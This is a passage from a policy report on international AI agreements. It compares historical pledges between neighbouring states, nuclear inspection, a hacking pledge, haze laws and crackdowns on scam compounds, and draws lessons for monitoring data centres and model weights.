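Poorer states may be willing to comply but lack the staff. Trager and colleagues suggest that the new organisation could monitor companies for any government that asked, leaving the government to impose the penalties. They point to aviation, where experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials in Kyrgyzstan after a safety audit in 2016. Without such help, certification could penalise countries for being poor. The MIRI draft's appendix suggests that governments buy small clusters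 or offer their owners cheap electricity at a monitored site. It does not explain who would pay for this in a poor country.

The MIRI draft would also restrict research, because better methods would make small, unmonitored clusters more dangerous. Governments might interview AI researchers and track where they worked. In a country with weak courts, officials could easily use these powers against critics. Scher and colleagues accept that abuse is possible, and propose limiting it through narrow legal powers, joint control and transparency. They argue that a race to superintelligence is more likely to produce tyranny, since it could leave a few people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely or distant has little reason to accept that comparison.

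The same disagreement applies to the benefits that would be lost. Existing models would stay available, and developers could still build tools for medicine, science or driving. But a country that wanted a large general model in its own language could not train one above 10^24 FLOP, while American and Chinese companies could keep selling the stronger models they already had. The drafters admit that their plan gives up useful technology. They think a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify giving it up, and that governments could lift the limits once researchers had learned to make such systems safe.

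Neither Washington nor Beijing appeared worried enough in mid-2025 to sign an agreement, so smaller steps have been proposed, such as a hotline between the two governments, advance notice of large training runs, and shared standards for open models that might help someone make a biological weapon. Other countries could begin by telling each other the number and location of their large data centres.

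## Promises between neighbours not to let territory be used for attacks

Neighbouring governments have long promised each other that neither will let anyone use its territory to attack the other, which is a simpler promise than any in the AI drafts. Such a territory pledge commits named states in writing to roughly what the general duty of due diligence requires of every state. The governments can also go further by naming particular groups, setting a deadline and appointing a committee to hear complaints. Most of these pledges concern armed groups that live on one side of a border and fight on the other.

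### South Africa and Mozambique

In the early 1980s, Mozambique and South Africa each supported the other's enemies. Mozambique backed the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement fighting white minority rule in South Africa, and let its members live in Mozambique. South Africa armed and trained Renamo, a rebel force that was wrecking Mozambique's economy. By January 1984 the rebels had destroyed 140 villages, 840 schools and 900 rural shops, according to official figures cited in *South African Strategy Towards Mozambique Since Nkomati* (Davies, 1987).

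The two governments signed the *Agreement on Non-Aggression and Good Neighbourliness*, usually called the Nkomati Accord, on 16 March 1984. Under Article 3, neither may let others use its territory as "a base, thoroughfare, or in any other way" to prepare violence against the other. The article also lists 11 specific duties. For example, each state must close training centres, arms depots, command posts and rebel radio stations, and must prevent recruitment. Neither may use a third country to get round the promise.

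A Joint Security Commission of senior officials from both sides was to consider complaints and recommend remedies. It had no outside members and no power to punish anyone.

Mozambique wanted the war to end so that its economy could recover. According to Davies, it also calculated that if South Africa broke its promise, everyone would see that South Africa was the aggressor. South Africa wanted the ANC out of Mozambique and hoped that Western governments would accept it as the leading power in the region.

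Mozambique kept its side of the agreement. Within days its police were searching ANC members' homes, and within weeks the government had made large numbers of them leave. The ANC could keep only a diplomatic office with ten staff.

South Africa did not. The country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC), which investigated the crimes of the apartheid era, found that Renamo had received a two-year stockpile of weapons in the two months before the signing. One air drop in May 1983 had included 450 AK-47 rifles, 800 hand grenades and nearly 900,000 rounds of one type of ammunition. The TRC concluded that after the signing, support for Renamo "never ceased; it simply changed its form". According to Davies, more of it passed through front companies and third countries such as Malawi, and South African officers stayed further in the background.

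Mozambique raised the violations in the joint commission, where South African officials blamed people acting without permission. At the end of 1984, Mozambique threatened to publish its evidence, and South African foreign minister Pik Botha replied that his government was respecting "both the letter and the spirit of the accord", according to Mozambique History Net's *Mozambique's International*.

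Proof that South Africa had broken the Accord emerged on 28 August 1985, when Mozambican and Zimbabwean troops captured Renamo's headquarters at Gorongosa and found a diary kept by the rebel leader's secretary. It recorded South African deliveries up to June 1985, and advice from South African officers to avoid the Mozambican army and attack economic targets instead. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Admits It Broke Treaty* reported that Botha admitted the violations in September, though he called them "technical". The breaches included regular supplies of weapons, new landing strips and at least one submarine trip for rebel leaders. Botha's deputy had also secretly visited the headquarters three times. Minutes of a 1986 meeting, kept by South African History Online, show Botha accepting the diary's dates and venues but disputing its account of the conversations.

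It is still unclear who in Pretoria knew. The TRC thought the army had apparently not told the cabinet, or even President P. W. Botha. That is hard to reconcile with a deputy minister's three visits, which the foreign minister could not convincingly explain to the TRC.

Mozambique then insisted on suspending the joint commission. South Africa blamed the commission's collapse on Mozambique's withdrawal, but the Mozambican security minister replied that such a body "becomes impotent" when one side deliberately ignores the agreement, according to Mozambique History Net's *Dossier MZ-0007, part 10*. By 1987 Renamo had about 20,000 men and was active in all ten provinces. A declassified CIA assessment found that it could by then largely arm itself with captured weapons, so even if South Africa had really stopped supplying it, that might have come too late to stop the war.

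### Bhutan and India

Bhutan drove Indian separatist fighters out of its territory before it signed a treaty promising India not to shelter them. The fighters, from north-eastern India, had fled to Bhutan after the Indian army began an offensive against them at the end of 1990. By 2003 three groups had about 30 camps in Bhutan's southern jungles. *Bhutan's "Operation All Clear"* (Banerjee and Laishram, 2004) gives an estimate of 3,500 fighters, while the Indian army thought there were about 1,500.

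India asked for action as early as 1996. The king of Bhutan agreed that the problem was serious, but said that he needed time and would regard any Indian operation in Bhutan as an act of aggression. He had good reason to hesitate, because his army had only 6,000 soldiers and no experience of war, and his government feared reprisals against more than 66,000 people in 304 villages. In 1997 he sent an officer south to set up a command centre. That officer, by then a general, later recalled in The Bhutanese's *The militants matched us almost evenly in manpower & weapons* that the militants had almost matched the army in men and weapons.

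Meanwhile, Bhutan tried to persuade the groups to leave. Its officials held five rounds of talks with the largest, the United Liberation Front of Assam, which agreed in 2001 to close four camps but moved them instead. Amnesty International reported in December 2003 that the groups had ignored a 30 June deadline to leave or face military action. Some people in Delhi suspected the king of stalling to have something to bargain with.

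The army attacked on 15 December 2003 and had burnt the last camp by 5 January. India's army chief said that about 650 militants had surrendered or been killed or captured. India provided supplies and medical help, and its soldiers waited on their own side of the border to catch anyone who fled.

Bhutan had several reasons to act. It depended on India for food and trade, and its leaders must have considered that India might attack the camps on its own. The militants were also supporting a new opposition movement among Bhutanese refugees, which made them a threat to Bhutan as well as India.

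A year later India's government told its parliament that Bhutan had promised not to let insurgents use its territory again. The two countries had also set up a joint border security group, which had met twice, according to the Lok Sabha's *Indo-Bhutan Group on Border Management* (2004). The formal pledge is in Article 2 of their new friendship treaty (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2007), which requires each government to keep its territory free of "activities harmful to the national security and interest of the other".

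Article 2 does not define harmful activities or specify who decides what counts as one. The 1949 version, reprinted in APFA News' *Bhutan no longer to be guided by India on foreign affairs*, had committed Bhutan to follow India's advice on foreign policy. Replacing it gave Bhutan formal control of its own diplomacy, which was much of the article's value to Bhutan. India got a lasting promise, but Bhutan had already cleared the camps, so the treaty did not cause their removal.

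### Iran and Iraq

Some Iranian Kurdish opposition groups have been based in northern Iraq since the 1980s. Iran calls them terrorists and accuses them of fuelling the 2022 protests. After Iran fired missiles and drones at their camps, the Iranian and Iraqi security chiefs signed an agreement in March 2023. Iraq presumably hoped the agreement would end the strikes.

Under the agreement, Iraq promised to disarm the groups, move them away from the border and prevent attacks on Iran from Iraqi territory, according to The National's *Iran says Iraq has agreed to expel Iranian Kurdish opposition groups* (2026). The groups were to hand over their heavy weapons and move to camps farther inside the country, while the UN refugee agency dealt with asylum claims. That July, Iran's military chief gave Iraq until September to disarm them and threatened to resume attacks if it failed, according to an October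 2026 report in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Iran alone would decide whether Iraq had complied.

Iraq has closed 80 of the groups' bases and handed their heavy weapons to the Peshmerga, the forces of Iraq's self-governing Kurdistan Region, according to Shafaq News' *Iraq reviews Iran security agreement with KRI delegation*. The region's interior minister said the joint committee set up under the agreement had completed its task and the groups were no longer a military threat along the border. But Iran repeatedly called these measures insufficient and kept striking the camps.

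The two sides seem to disagree about what Iraq promised. An adviser to the Kurdish leader Masoud Barzani told Asharq Al-Awsat that the agreement required the groups to move more than 40 kilometres from the border, and that they had done so. Iran now wants them out of Iraq altogether. Its case became stronger during the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, when American media reported that Kurdish fighters in Iraq were preparing for a possible operation inside Iran. Keeping the groups 40 kilometres from the border may be enough to prevent a night raid, but not to stop them from joining a war. President Trump said in early March that he did not intend to involve them, according to the Russian news agency Interfax. But the president of the Kurdistan Region, Nechirvan Barzani, said in October that the groups had behaved "in a highly irresponsible manner".

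Officials from both countries met in Baghdad on 19 October. The next day Iran's ambassador announced that Iraq had agreed to expel the groups' members or hand them over. Iraq's official account of the meeting mentioned no such agreement, and the Kurdish adviser denied that the Iranians had raised it. Because the two sides disagree about what was said at the meeting, the committee is unlikely to be able to establish what is happening in a remote mountain valley.

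Iraq's government also made a promise about land it does not fully control. In early December 2026 it was still arguing with the Kurdish authorities over border crossings, officially because of oil smuggling. A senior Kurdish politician called deploying the Iraqi army there a "red line", according to The Straits Times' *Kurdish leader says agreement reached with Baghdad to protect Kurdish rights*.

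### Pakistan and Afghanistan

Pakistan accuses Afghanistan's Taliban government of sheltering the Pakistani Taliban (TTP), an alliance of armed groups that attacks targets in Pakistan. The Afghan government denies it. In October 2025, after the Afghan government accused Pakistan of air strikes on Afghan territory, border fighting killed dozens of soldiers and civilians. A 48-hour truce began on 15 October, and the two sides agreed to a longer ceasefire in Doha a few days later.

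It is not clear that Afghanistan promised not to let its territory be used for attacks. TRT World's *Pakistan, Afghanistan agree to immediate ceasefire in Doha talks* reports that Qatar, which mediated alongside Turkey, announced an end to the fighting, joint mechanisms to keep the peace and further meetings. Pakistan's defence minister said that attacks from Afghan territory would stop immediately. Any such promise by the Afghan government would have been to stop attacks that it denied were happening.

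Outside evidence supports Pakistan's main claim. The UN estimated in 2024 that 6,000 to 6,500 TTP fighters were in Afghanistan. A UN report also found that the group receives "substantial logistical and operational support" from the Afghan government, according to TRT World's *Truce holds between Pakistan and Afghanistan as Muttaqi returns from India visit*.

On 30 October 2025 Pakistan and Afghanistan agreed in Istanbul to set up a "monitoring and verification mechanism" that would also "impose penalties on the violating party". They left the details to a meeting on 6 November, according to Pakistan Today's *Pakistan, Afghanistan agree to continue ceasefire as Istanbul talks gain traction* (2025), so they still had to decide who would do the monitoring and what the penalties would be. The talks broke down by 7 November, according to Star's *Geçen yıl yakalanmışlardı! Afganistan, 3 Pakistan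 askerini serbest bıraktı* (2026). In February 2026 Afghanistan released three captured Pakistani soldiers to a Saudi delegation, so the two sides could still make small deals through an intermediary.

By late August, talks between Afghanistan and Pakistan under Qatari, Turkish, Saudi and Chinese mediation had produced no tangible result, according to Sputnik Afghanistan. Pakistan said in September that Afghan measures against the TTP had had little effect, which implies that there had been some, according to Rahmati's *Pakistan Welcomes China's Mediation but Says More Action Needed* (2026). At the end of October, the Afghan government's spokesman said that mediators were still carrying messages but accused Pakistan of refusing to talk, according to Khaama Press' *Taliban Says Pakistan Rejects Dialogue* (2026). In early December, more than a year after the ceasefire, Pakistan called for a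 separate counterterrorism working group to discuss its main complaint, according to Ariana News' *Pakistan calls for counterterrorism working group as Qatar reaffirms support* (2026).

### The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda

These two countries signed the *Peace Agreement* (2025) in Washington on 27 June 2025. It has the most elaborate arrangements of the five. Its territory pledge requires each country to take all necessary measures to ensure that hostile activities against the other are not "initiated, planned, carried out, directed, or financed" from its territory. Both must also stop supporting armed groups.

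Rwanda wanted Congo to eliminate the Democratic Forces for the Liberation of Rwanda (FDLR), an armed group in eastern Congo whose history is tied to the 1994 genocide of Rwanda's Tutsi. Congo wanted Rwandan troops to leave its territory. Congo also accuses Rwanda of backing M23, a rebel movement that has seized large areas of the east. Rwanda denies backing the group. The agreement leaves M23 to separate talks in Qatar.

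The negotiators attached a plan from October 2024, under which Congo would "neutralize" the FDLR while Rwanda lifted its "defensive measures", both within 90 days. Counted from the signing, that period ended in late September 2025. Military, intelligence and foreign ministry officials from both countries were to meet every month, with American and Qatari observers, and write a joint report. A separate oversight committee, which also includes the United States, Qatar and the African Union, hears complaints but tries to decide by consensus. The plan lists several risks and a remedy for most of them, but no remedy for the "lack of mutual political will and trust" between the two governments.

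The presidents endorsed the agreement in Washington on 4 December 2025. Six days later M23 captured the Congolese city of Uvira, though it withdrew after a few days, according to allAfrica's *Accord de Washington* (2026).

In July 2026 Congo announced that the FDLR had signed a protocol to disarm and gather its fighters in camps. KT Press' *From Neutralization to Advocacy* (2026), an article on a Rwandan news site, argues that the signature alone proves nothing and that the group must lose its ability to recruit, hold weapons and fight. That standard is reasonable, but the same site's *US Commends Rwanda For Delivering as Kinshasa Dodges Peace Deal* (2026), which quotes American praise for Rwanda's compliance, also asserts, without giving evidence, that Congo still pays and arms the FDLR. A contact group of the United States and European governments has taken up part of the Rwandan complaint,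 urging Congo to set a realistic timetable and warning that cooperating with the FDLR would break Congo's commitments.

Military planners from both countries met in Germany from 20 to 22 October 2026 to work on a draft order for the operation. The American statement on the meeting gave no new deadline, although the original 90 days had run out more than a year earlier, according to KT Press' *DR Congo Commits to Provide Timetable for Neutralisation of FDLR* (2026). On the anniversary in December, Congo's foreign minister acknowledged that results were limited. allAfrica's *Bilan mitigé des accords de Washington, un an après leur signature* (2026) reported that independent monitors found the two countries had carried out only part of their commitments.

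### Why some hosts kept their promises

The table compares the cases on four things that might explain their outcomes.

| Case | Host's control of its territory | Host's willingness | Shared definition of the forbidden act | Someone trusted to establish facts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa and Mozambique | Strong in South Africa, weaker in Mozambique | Mozambique willing; South Africa's military unwilling | Yes, in great detail | No, only the parties' own officials | ANC mostly expelled; Renamo kept fighting |
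| Bhutan and India | Weak in the south until the army was ready | Reluctant, then firm | Yes in practice: the camps | Hardly needed, since both sides knew of the camps | Camps destroyed |
| Iraq and Iran | Divided between Baghdad and the Kurdish authorities | Partial | No: Iraq moved the groups, Iran wants them gone | No | 80 bases closed; Iranian strikes continued |
| Afghanistan and Pakistan | Uncertain | Doubtful | No | No: Afghanistan denies what the UN reports | Talks without result |
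| Congo and Rwanda | Weak in eastern Congo | Doubtful on both sides | Disputed, especially "neutralize" | Outsiders take part, but the parties must agree | Partly carried out |

Willingness to comply best explains what happened after the Nkomati Accord. South Africa's military could have stopped supplying Renamo, and the accord listed precisely what it must not do, but it kept sending supplies. Mozambique was poorer and had less control of its territory, yet it expelled most ANC members within weeks.

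Bhutan's army attacked because the government was willing to act, and weak control explains much of the seven-year delay. For Iraq, what matters most is the lack of a shared definition of what it must do. Closing 80 bases would be substantial compliance if Iraq's duty is to move the groups, but little progress if its duty is to expel them. Better control would help Iraq, though Iran might still be dissatisfied.

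If the UN is right that Afghanistan's government supports the TTP, unwillingness is again the best explanation. A trusted investigator could make the government's denials harder to maintain, but could not make it act. Unwillingness also seems to be the main problem between Congo and Rwanda, because each can justify its own delay by pointing to the other's. Congo's weak control of the east is nearly as important, since even a sincere Congolese government would struggle to disarm the FDLR while fighting M23.

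Willingness is hard to use as an explanation, however, because outsiders usually infer it from whether a government acted, which makes it circular to say that the government acted because it was willing. Bhutan and South Africa are the best cases here because there is separate evidence of how willing each government was. Bhutan began preparing its army years before the attack, and the Gorongosa diary recorded what South African officers said in private.

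Pressure from a stronger neighbour may explain some of this willingness. Mozambique was close to economic collapse, Bhutan depended on Indian trade, and Iraq faced Iranian missiles. But Pakistan has not got what it wants from Afghanistan through pressure, although it is also much stronger.

Five cases are too few to settle how the four factors affect compliance. Even if each factor could only be present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, and five cases could cover at most five of them. These cases are also well known because people fought over them, while a pledge that keeps a border quiet for 20 years attracts little attention, so the sample probably makes pledges look worse than they are. Three of the disputes are still unfinished. The cases can still disprove general rules. Nkomati shows that a detailed text does not guarantee compliance, and the Washington agreement shows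 that outside observers do not guarantee it either.

Some features of these pledges would carry over to AI. A large data centre is as visible and fixed as a camp, so neighbours could list forbidden uses of computing power as precisely as Nkomati listed arms depots and radio stations. Pledges would be harder to apply to model weights, which are neither visible nor fixed. A host that wipes one server cannot show that no other copy exists, and moving a file 40 kilometres from the border does not make the neighbour safer. Stockpiling would also be a greater problem than it was with Renamo, whose two-year supply would eventually have run out if the rebels had not captured more weapons. A group that receives a model the day before a pledge takes effect can go on using it for as long as it has chips.

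## Promises backed by inspection, joint policing or sanctions

The pledges about armed groups mostly left each government to judge the other's conduct. Argentina and Brazil went further and let each other's inspectors into their nuclear plants. Other governments have backed promises or complaints with sanctions, fines on foreign companies, power cuts and joint raids. Inspection has worked well for nuclear material, but the other tools have had mixed results at best.

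### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

In the 1970s and 1980s, Argentina and Brazil were both learning to enrich uranium and produce plutonium, which can fuel a power station or a bomb. Their military governments kept much of this work secret. A Brazilian document from 1984 listed nuclear explosives, officially for peaceful purposes, among the programme's aims. No evidence has emerged that either country began to build a bomb, but neither could be sure that the other wasn't building one. Both refused at the time to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair because it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

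In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes, and set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to verify that they did. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), Argentine inspectors check Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. The inspectors work in their own countries' nuclear industries and join ABACC only for particular missions. They therefore know how a plant should look, and they have good reason to inspect carefully, because a secret bomb programme next door would threaten their own country. Each government appoints two of the four members of the agency's governing commission.

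ABACC carried out 112 inspections in 2024. In 48 of them, inspectors checked a site's whole stock of nuclear material. Another 47 were interim or short-notice visits, and 17 were unannounced. Between visits, the agency used 1,265 seals to detect whether anyone had opened a container, and monitored sites with 47 of its own cameras. The work took 543 inspector-days across 75 sites, or about seven per site. The agency found no evidence that Argentina or Brazil had broken the agreement. It carried out 119 inspections in 2025.

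Two friendly governments might agree to overlook each other's cheating, so Argentina and Brazil also brought in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites worldwide. Their four-party agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, reprinted in Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), took effect in 1994. It requires the IAEA to take its own measurements as well as check ABACC's findings. If the IAEA cannot confirm that all the nuclear material is still in peaceful use, its board can report the matter to the UN Security Council. To protect industrial secrets, the agreement requires IAEA inspectors, at a government's request, to examine sensitive plant designs on site without taking copies away.

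The rivals accepted all this partly because their politics had changed. Civilian presidents replaced the military governments in 1983 and 1985, and began visiting each other's nuclear sites years before inspectors did. Both countries wanted more trade with each other. Suspicion had also led the United States to block exports of powerful computers that Brazil's state oil company and universities wanted. Inspection by a neighbour was easier to defend at home than a treaty that many people saw as favouring the great powers. The governments also kept the right to develop nuclear-powered submarines, under special procedures agreed with the IAEA.

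The rivalry between Brazil and Argentina may have been less dangerous than it looked. In Correio Braziliense's *Por que o Brasil não tem bomba atômica, como propõe Renan Santos?* (2026), the historian Carlo Patti argues that Brazil never faced a serious threat from Argentina. If so, ABACC, the two countries' joint nuclear inspection agency, shows that inspections can reassure governments that already want to get along, but not that they would restrain governments close to war. The political agreement can also weaken. The article is about a presidential candidate who said in August 2026 that Brazil would have to discuss having atomic bombs.

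ABACC is also much better at checking declared sites than at finding secret ones. Argentina and Brazil long resisted the IAEA's stronger rules, which give inspectors more power to look for undeclared activity, partly to protect their own technology.

A similar system could work for large data centres. Engineers from a neighbouring country could count the AI chips, seal unused ones and return without warning. A week of inspection per site would be a small burden for a building that earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But the system relies on counting objects that a thief cannot duplicate. Inspectors can detect stolen uranium because the stock is short, but they could not detect a stolen model this way, because the thief can copy it and leave the original in place.

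### The United States and China promise not to steal trade secrets

The 2015 US-China pledge on commercial hacking is the closest precedent for a promise about stolen weights, although the two countries do not share a border. The pledge covered files that intruders copy over a network from a company in one country for use in another.

In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies to steal their secrets, and by August 2015 the US government was preparing sanctions. On 25 September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", as quoted in SC Media's *China cyber incursions drop, but more focused, report*. The pledge covered theft meant to give companies a commercial advantage, not ordinary spying. The two governments also agreed to help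 investigate each other's complaints, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline. They appointed no inspectors or judges, so each side judged for itself whether the other was keeping its word.

The best-known public figures come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It lists 262 break-ins between early 2013 and June 2016 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected were based in China. Of these, 182 hit networks in the United States, according to The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline* (2016). The monthly counts include every break-in still active that month, so one that lasted half a year appears six times. The figures for individual months in the table are from Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*, and Lawfare gives the range for the months after the pledge.

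| Month | Active break-ins |
|---|---|
| April 2014 | More than 70 |
| July 2015 | 40 |
| From autumn 2015 | Fewer than 10 a month |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 |

Nearly half of the fall therefore came before the pledge, and FireEye thought the pledge had only a small effect. Its report pointed to other causes. Xi was reorganising the army and bringing its hackers under central control, while his campaign against corruption made it riskier for officers to steal secrets for private profit. Researchers had also publicly exposed Chinese hacking units in 2013. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* discusses the charges against the five officers. Some American officials gave these charges more credit for the fall, since activity began to drop noticeably soon after them.

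FireEye probably gave the diplomacy too little credit. The number of break-ins fell from 40 to under 10 between July and autumn 2015, while Washington was threatening sanctions and negotiating with China. An army reform that had been under way for much longer does not easily explain such a sudden drop, though the threat and the promise came too close together for anyone to separate their effects. In June 2016, American security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its word, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

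The counts also cover only what FireEye could see, so a drop could mean that hackers had become more careful rather than less active. At least 13 of the groups were still breaking into networks after the pledge, and their targets included chipmakers. A FireEye analyst quoted in FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) thought China was "recalculating" how to use cyber-espionage, not giving it up.

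The improvement did not last, according to American officials. In November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. The next month, US prosecutors charged two Chinese men with stealing from more than 45 American technology companies and linked the campaign to China's Ministry of State Security. The deputy attorney general called this a breach of the 2015 promise, and China denied the accusations. By then the United States had imposed tariffs on many Chinese goods, so China may have concluded that keeping the promise now did little to protect it from economic penalties.

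A pledge like this one needs good evidence of who broke in and a penalty that the other government wants to avoid. Stolen weights would make the evidence harder to interpret. An intelligence agency that copied a model for its own analysts could call the theft ordinary spying, which the 2015 text allows, and the same weights could later help a favoured company. The word "knowingly" also lets a government deny responsibility for private hackers, at least until someone has warned it about them.

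### Smoke from forest fires

For decades, farmers and plantation companies in Indonesia have cleared land by burning it. In dry years the smoke drifts over Singapore and Malaysia, where it closes schools and sends people to hospital. The evidence of where the smoke comes from is good, but its victims cannot hold most of the people responsible to account.

In 2002, the ten countries that then made up the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed an agreement on haze that crosses borders. It binds them to prevent and monitor fires, pass the necessary laws, and help each other put fires out. RSIS (2015), a school of international studies in Singapore, explains that a country where haze begins must also respond promptly when an affected neighbour asks for information. But the agreement sets no penalties, leaves disputes to negotiation, and allows foreign firefighters to enter only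 if the host country agrees.

The ASEAN haze agreement took effect in 2003 without Indonesia, where most of the fires burn. The law scholar Alan Khee-Jin Tan lists serious haze in 2004, 2006 and 2010, and Singapore's air pollution reached a record level in June 2013. Indonesia ratified the agreement in September 2014. A year later, after a severe drought, the region had one of its worst haze seasons. The 2015 season does not prove the agreement useless, because Indonesia had had little time to carry it out and drought makes fires harder to control. But another serious episode followed in 2019, five years after Indonesia ratified.

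Singapore did not wait, and its Transboundary Haze Pollution Act, also from September 2014, makes a company liable for haze in Singapore even if the company acted entirely abroad. The law covers those who contribute indirectly and those who take part in managing another company, according to UNEP's *Transboundary Haze Pollution Act 2014* (2014), so a parent firm cannot simply blame its subsidiary. The law also removes much of the difficulty of proving responsibility. If satellites and weather data show smoke blowing towards Singapore from a burning plantation while the air there is unhealthy, a court presumes that the fire contributed to the haze and that the plantation's owner or occupier is responsible, unless the company proves otherwise.

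A Singapore court can fine a company 100,000 Singapore dollars (about $70,000 in 2015) for each day of haze, up to a total of 2 million, according to The Star's *Singapore moves against Indonesian firms over haze* (2015). A company reaches that maximum after 20 days, so its fine doesn't increase if its land keeps burning. Victims can also sue for damages.

In September 2015 Singapore sent notices under its haze law to five companies, including the large paper producer Asia Pulp & Paper. By the following April the authorities had written to six of the group's suppliers, but only two had replied (Malay Mail, 2016). Singapore warned the firms that it could take their directors to court (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Singapore aims to prosecute Indonesian polluters under Haze Law*) and obtained a warrant for one director who missed an interview. This angered the Indonesian government.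 By late 2023, nine years after the law took effect, no company was known to have faced trial under it.

The reason is mostly practical. Singapore can take money from a company's bank account in Singapore or question a director who lands at its airport, but it cannot send officers to a plantation in Sumatra. It also needs Indonesian records to show who controls the land. In 2015, its ministers complained that Indonesia had not supplied the names of suspected companies. Indonesia was, however, investigating more than 100 companies itself, according to Mongabay's *Singapore takes legal action against 5 Indonesian companies over haze* (2015). The two governments might have achieved more by sharing evidence than by arguing over who could prosecute.

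Shops sometimes acted faster than the courts. In October 2015, several supermarket chains in Singapore stopped selling Asia Pulp & Paper's products, and the company lost sales without a verdict being needed.

A similar law could work against a large cloud company that repeatedly rents machines to people who attack a neighbouring country. Such a company probably has customers, offices or bank accounts in that country, and a presumption like Singapore's would give it a strong reason to keep good records. The law would need a more careful test of responsibility than one for smoke, because a satellite can see which plantation is on fire, but an attack that seems to come from one data centre may come from a customer who only routed traffic through it. The law would do little against a gang, which has no public business to boycott and hides its money from the neighbour.

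### Scam compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia

Online fraud from compounds near Thailand's borders is much closer to the misuse of open models. Criminal groups use computers in one country to rob people in others, often with workers they have tricked into coming and refuse to release. In eastern Myanmar, local militias control much of the land where the compounds stand. Cambodia's government controls its territory, but the US State Department reported in 2025 that senior Cambodian officials and businesspeople were said to be profiting from the trade.

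Thailand had long sold electricity to towns just inside Myanmar. On 5 February 2025, as part of a campaign against scam compounds near the border, it cut off about 20 megawatts of power, along with internet connections and fuel, to five border areas. Within weeks, under pressure from Thailand and China, militias had released more than 7,000 people from the compounds, and many then waited in camps until their governments could bring them home. But the operators switched to diesel generators and satellite internet, and ordinary residents lost power too. *Thailand's Efforts to Dismantle Scam Compounds Near Myanmar Border Fall Short* (Ahmad, 2025) reported an opposition lawmaker's criticism that the campaign had not done enough.

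No government in the region could have closed the satellite route from its own territory, so closing it depended on SpaceX. In October 2025 the company said that it had disabled more than 2,500 of its Starlink internet terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar.

Myanmar's army raided KK Park, one of the largest scam compounds, that same month and another, Shwe Kokko, in November. Demolition crews later knocked down buildings at both sites, but the scammers had not gone away, the Thai news site Prachatai reported in June 2026. That month a rights group said more than 5,300 people were still stuck in centres near the Thai border, according to Memphis Sun's *Over 5,000 people trapped in scam centers near Thailand-Myanmar border*.

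Some of the gangs had already moved. In The Nation Thailand's *RTP alleges scammers move bases from Myanmar to Cambodia* (2026), Thai police describe a new compound at Malai in Cambodia, about 50 kilometres from the border town of Poipet. They say gangs came there from Myanmar after the joint crackdown and chose a site farther inland partly to avoid the fighting between Thailand and Cambodia. That conflict gave Thailand reason to blame Cambodia, so the police are not a neutral source, but researchers and reporters describe similar movements within Cambodia.

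**Pressure on Cambodia.** Cambodia acted against scam centres after more powerful countries put pressure on it. In October 2025 the United States gave it 90 days to tackle them as part of a deal on lower tariffs, according to The Business Times' *After the raids, Asia's billion-dollar scam trade flickers back*. China demanded that it hand over Chen Zhi, the head of the Prince Group conglomerate, whom American prosecutors accused of running a vast fraud. The United States also seized $15 billion in bitcoin linked to the case. The seizure probably hurt more than any raid, because American courts could reach the money but not the buildings.

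Cambodia has arrested only a small share of the people working in its cyberscam industry. Over seven months, it arrested 5,106 suspects of 23 nationalities and deported 4,534 of them, according to Asia Sentinel's *Under Pressure, Cambodia Cleans Out Cyberscam Compounds*. It then arrested another 2,044 foreigners in a raid on 22 buildings in Bavet, near Vietnam. Together, these arrests equal about 7 per cent of the industry's workforce, which the UN's crime office estimates at 100,000 or more. Many others left before the police came, apparently after a warning. One researcher told Bloomberg that bosses had moved workers into hotels and told them to wait until the police checks were over.

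Cambodia's earlier ban on online gambling, announced in 2019 under apparent Chinese pressure, emptied the coastal town of Sihanoukville, but large compounds run by Chinese gangs soon returned. The trade earns an estimated $12.5 billion to $19 billion a year in Cambodia, so when one compound closes, others have a strong financial incentive to replace it. Deporting workers does little to stop their managers, who can hire new ones.

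Thailand went much further at O'Smach, a compound about 400 metres inside Cambodia. Its army attacked the site during border fighting in December 2025, saying Cambodian forces were using it as a military base. The compound had 157 buildings and, by Thai estimates, at least 10,000 people, all of whom had left by the time journalists toured it in April, according to The Straits Times' *What does a scam compound actually look like?*. The ceasefire left both armies where they stood, and in February the Los Angeles Times' *Images show abandoned belongings and mock police stations* (2026) reported that Thai soldiers had therefore stayed on Cambodian soil. Military force closed the compound within weeks, but it turned a dispute over crime into one over territory, and experts told The Straits Times that the industry was regrouping elsewhere in Cambodia.

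Cutting off power works only if the neighbour supplies the electricity and the target cannot easily replace it. A 45-megawatt training site draws more than twice the power that Thailand cut off, and running it on diesel for 90 days would be expensive, noisy and easy to notice. Two servers with a stolen model need about a thousandth of what Thailand cut off, which a small generator can supply. A gang that loses its power or expects a raid can copy the model to a disk and start again in another country the same day, without moving 10,000 people.

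## Writing, checking and enforcing an agreement between neighbours

Two neighbours could combine parts of the earlier proposals and precedents into one short agreement. No government has proposed the example below, and its parties are invented. Norda is rich and has a leading AI developer and a testing institute. Velia is poorer, earns much of its foreign income by renting out data centres, and only partly controls one of its border provinces.

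### Eight articles

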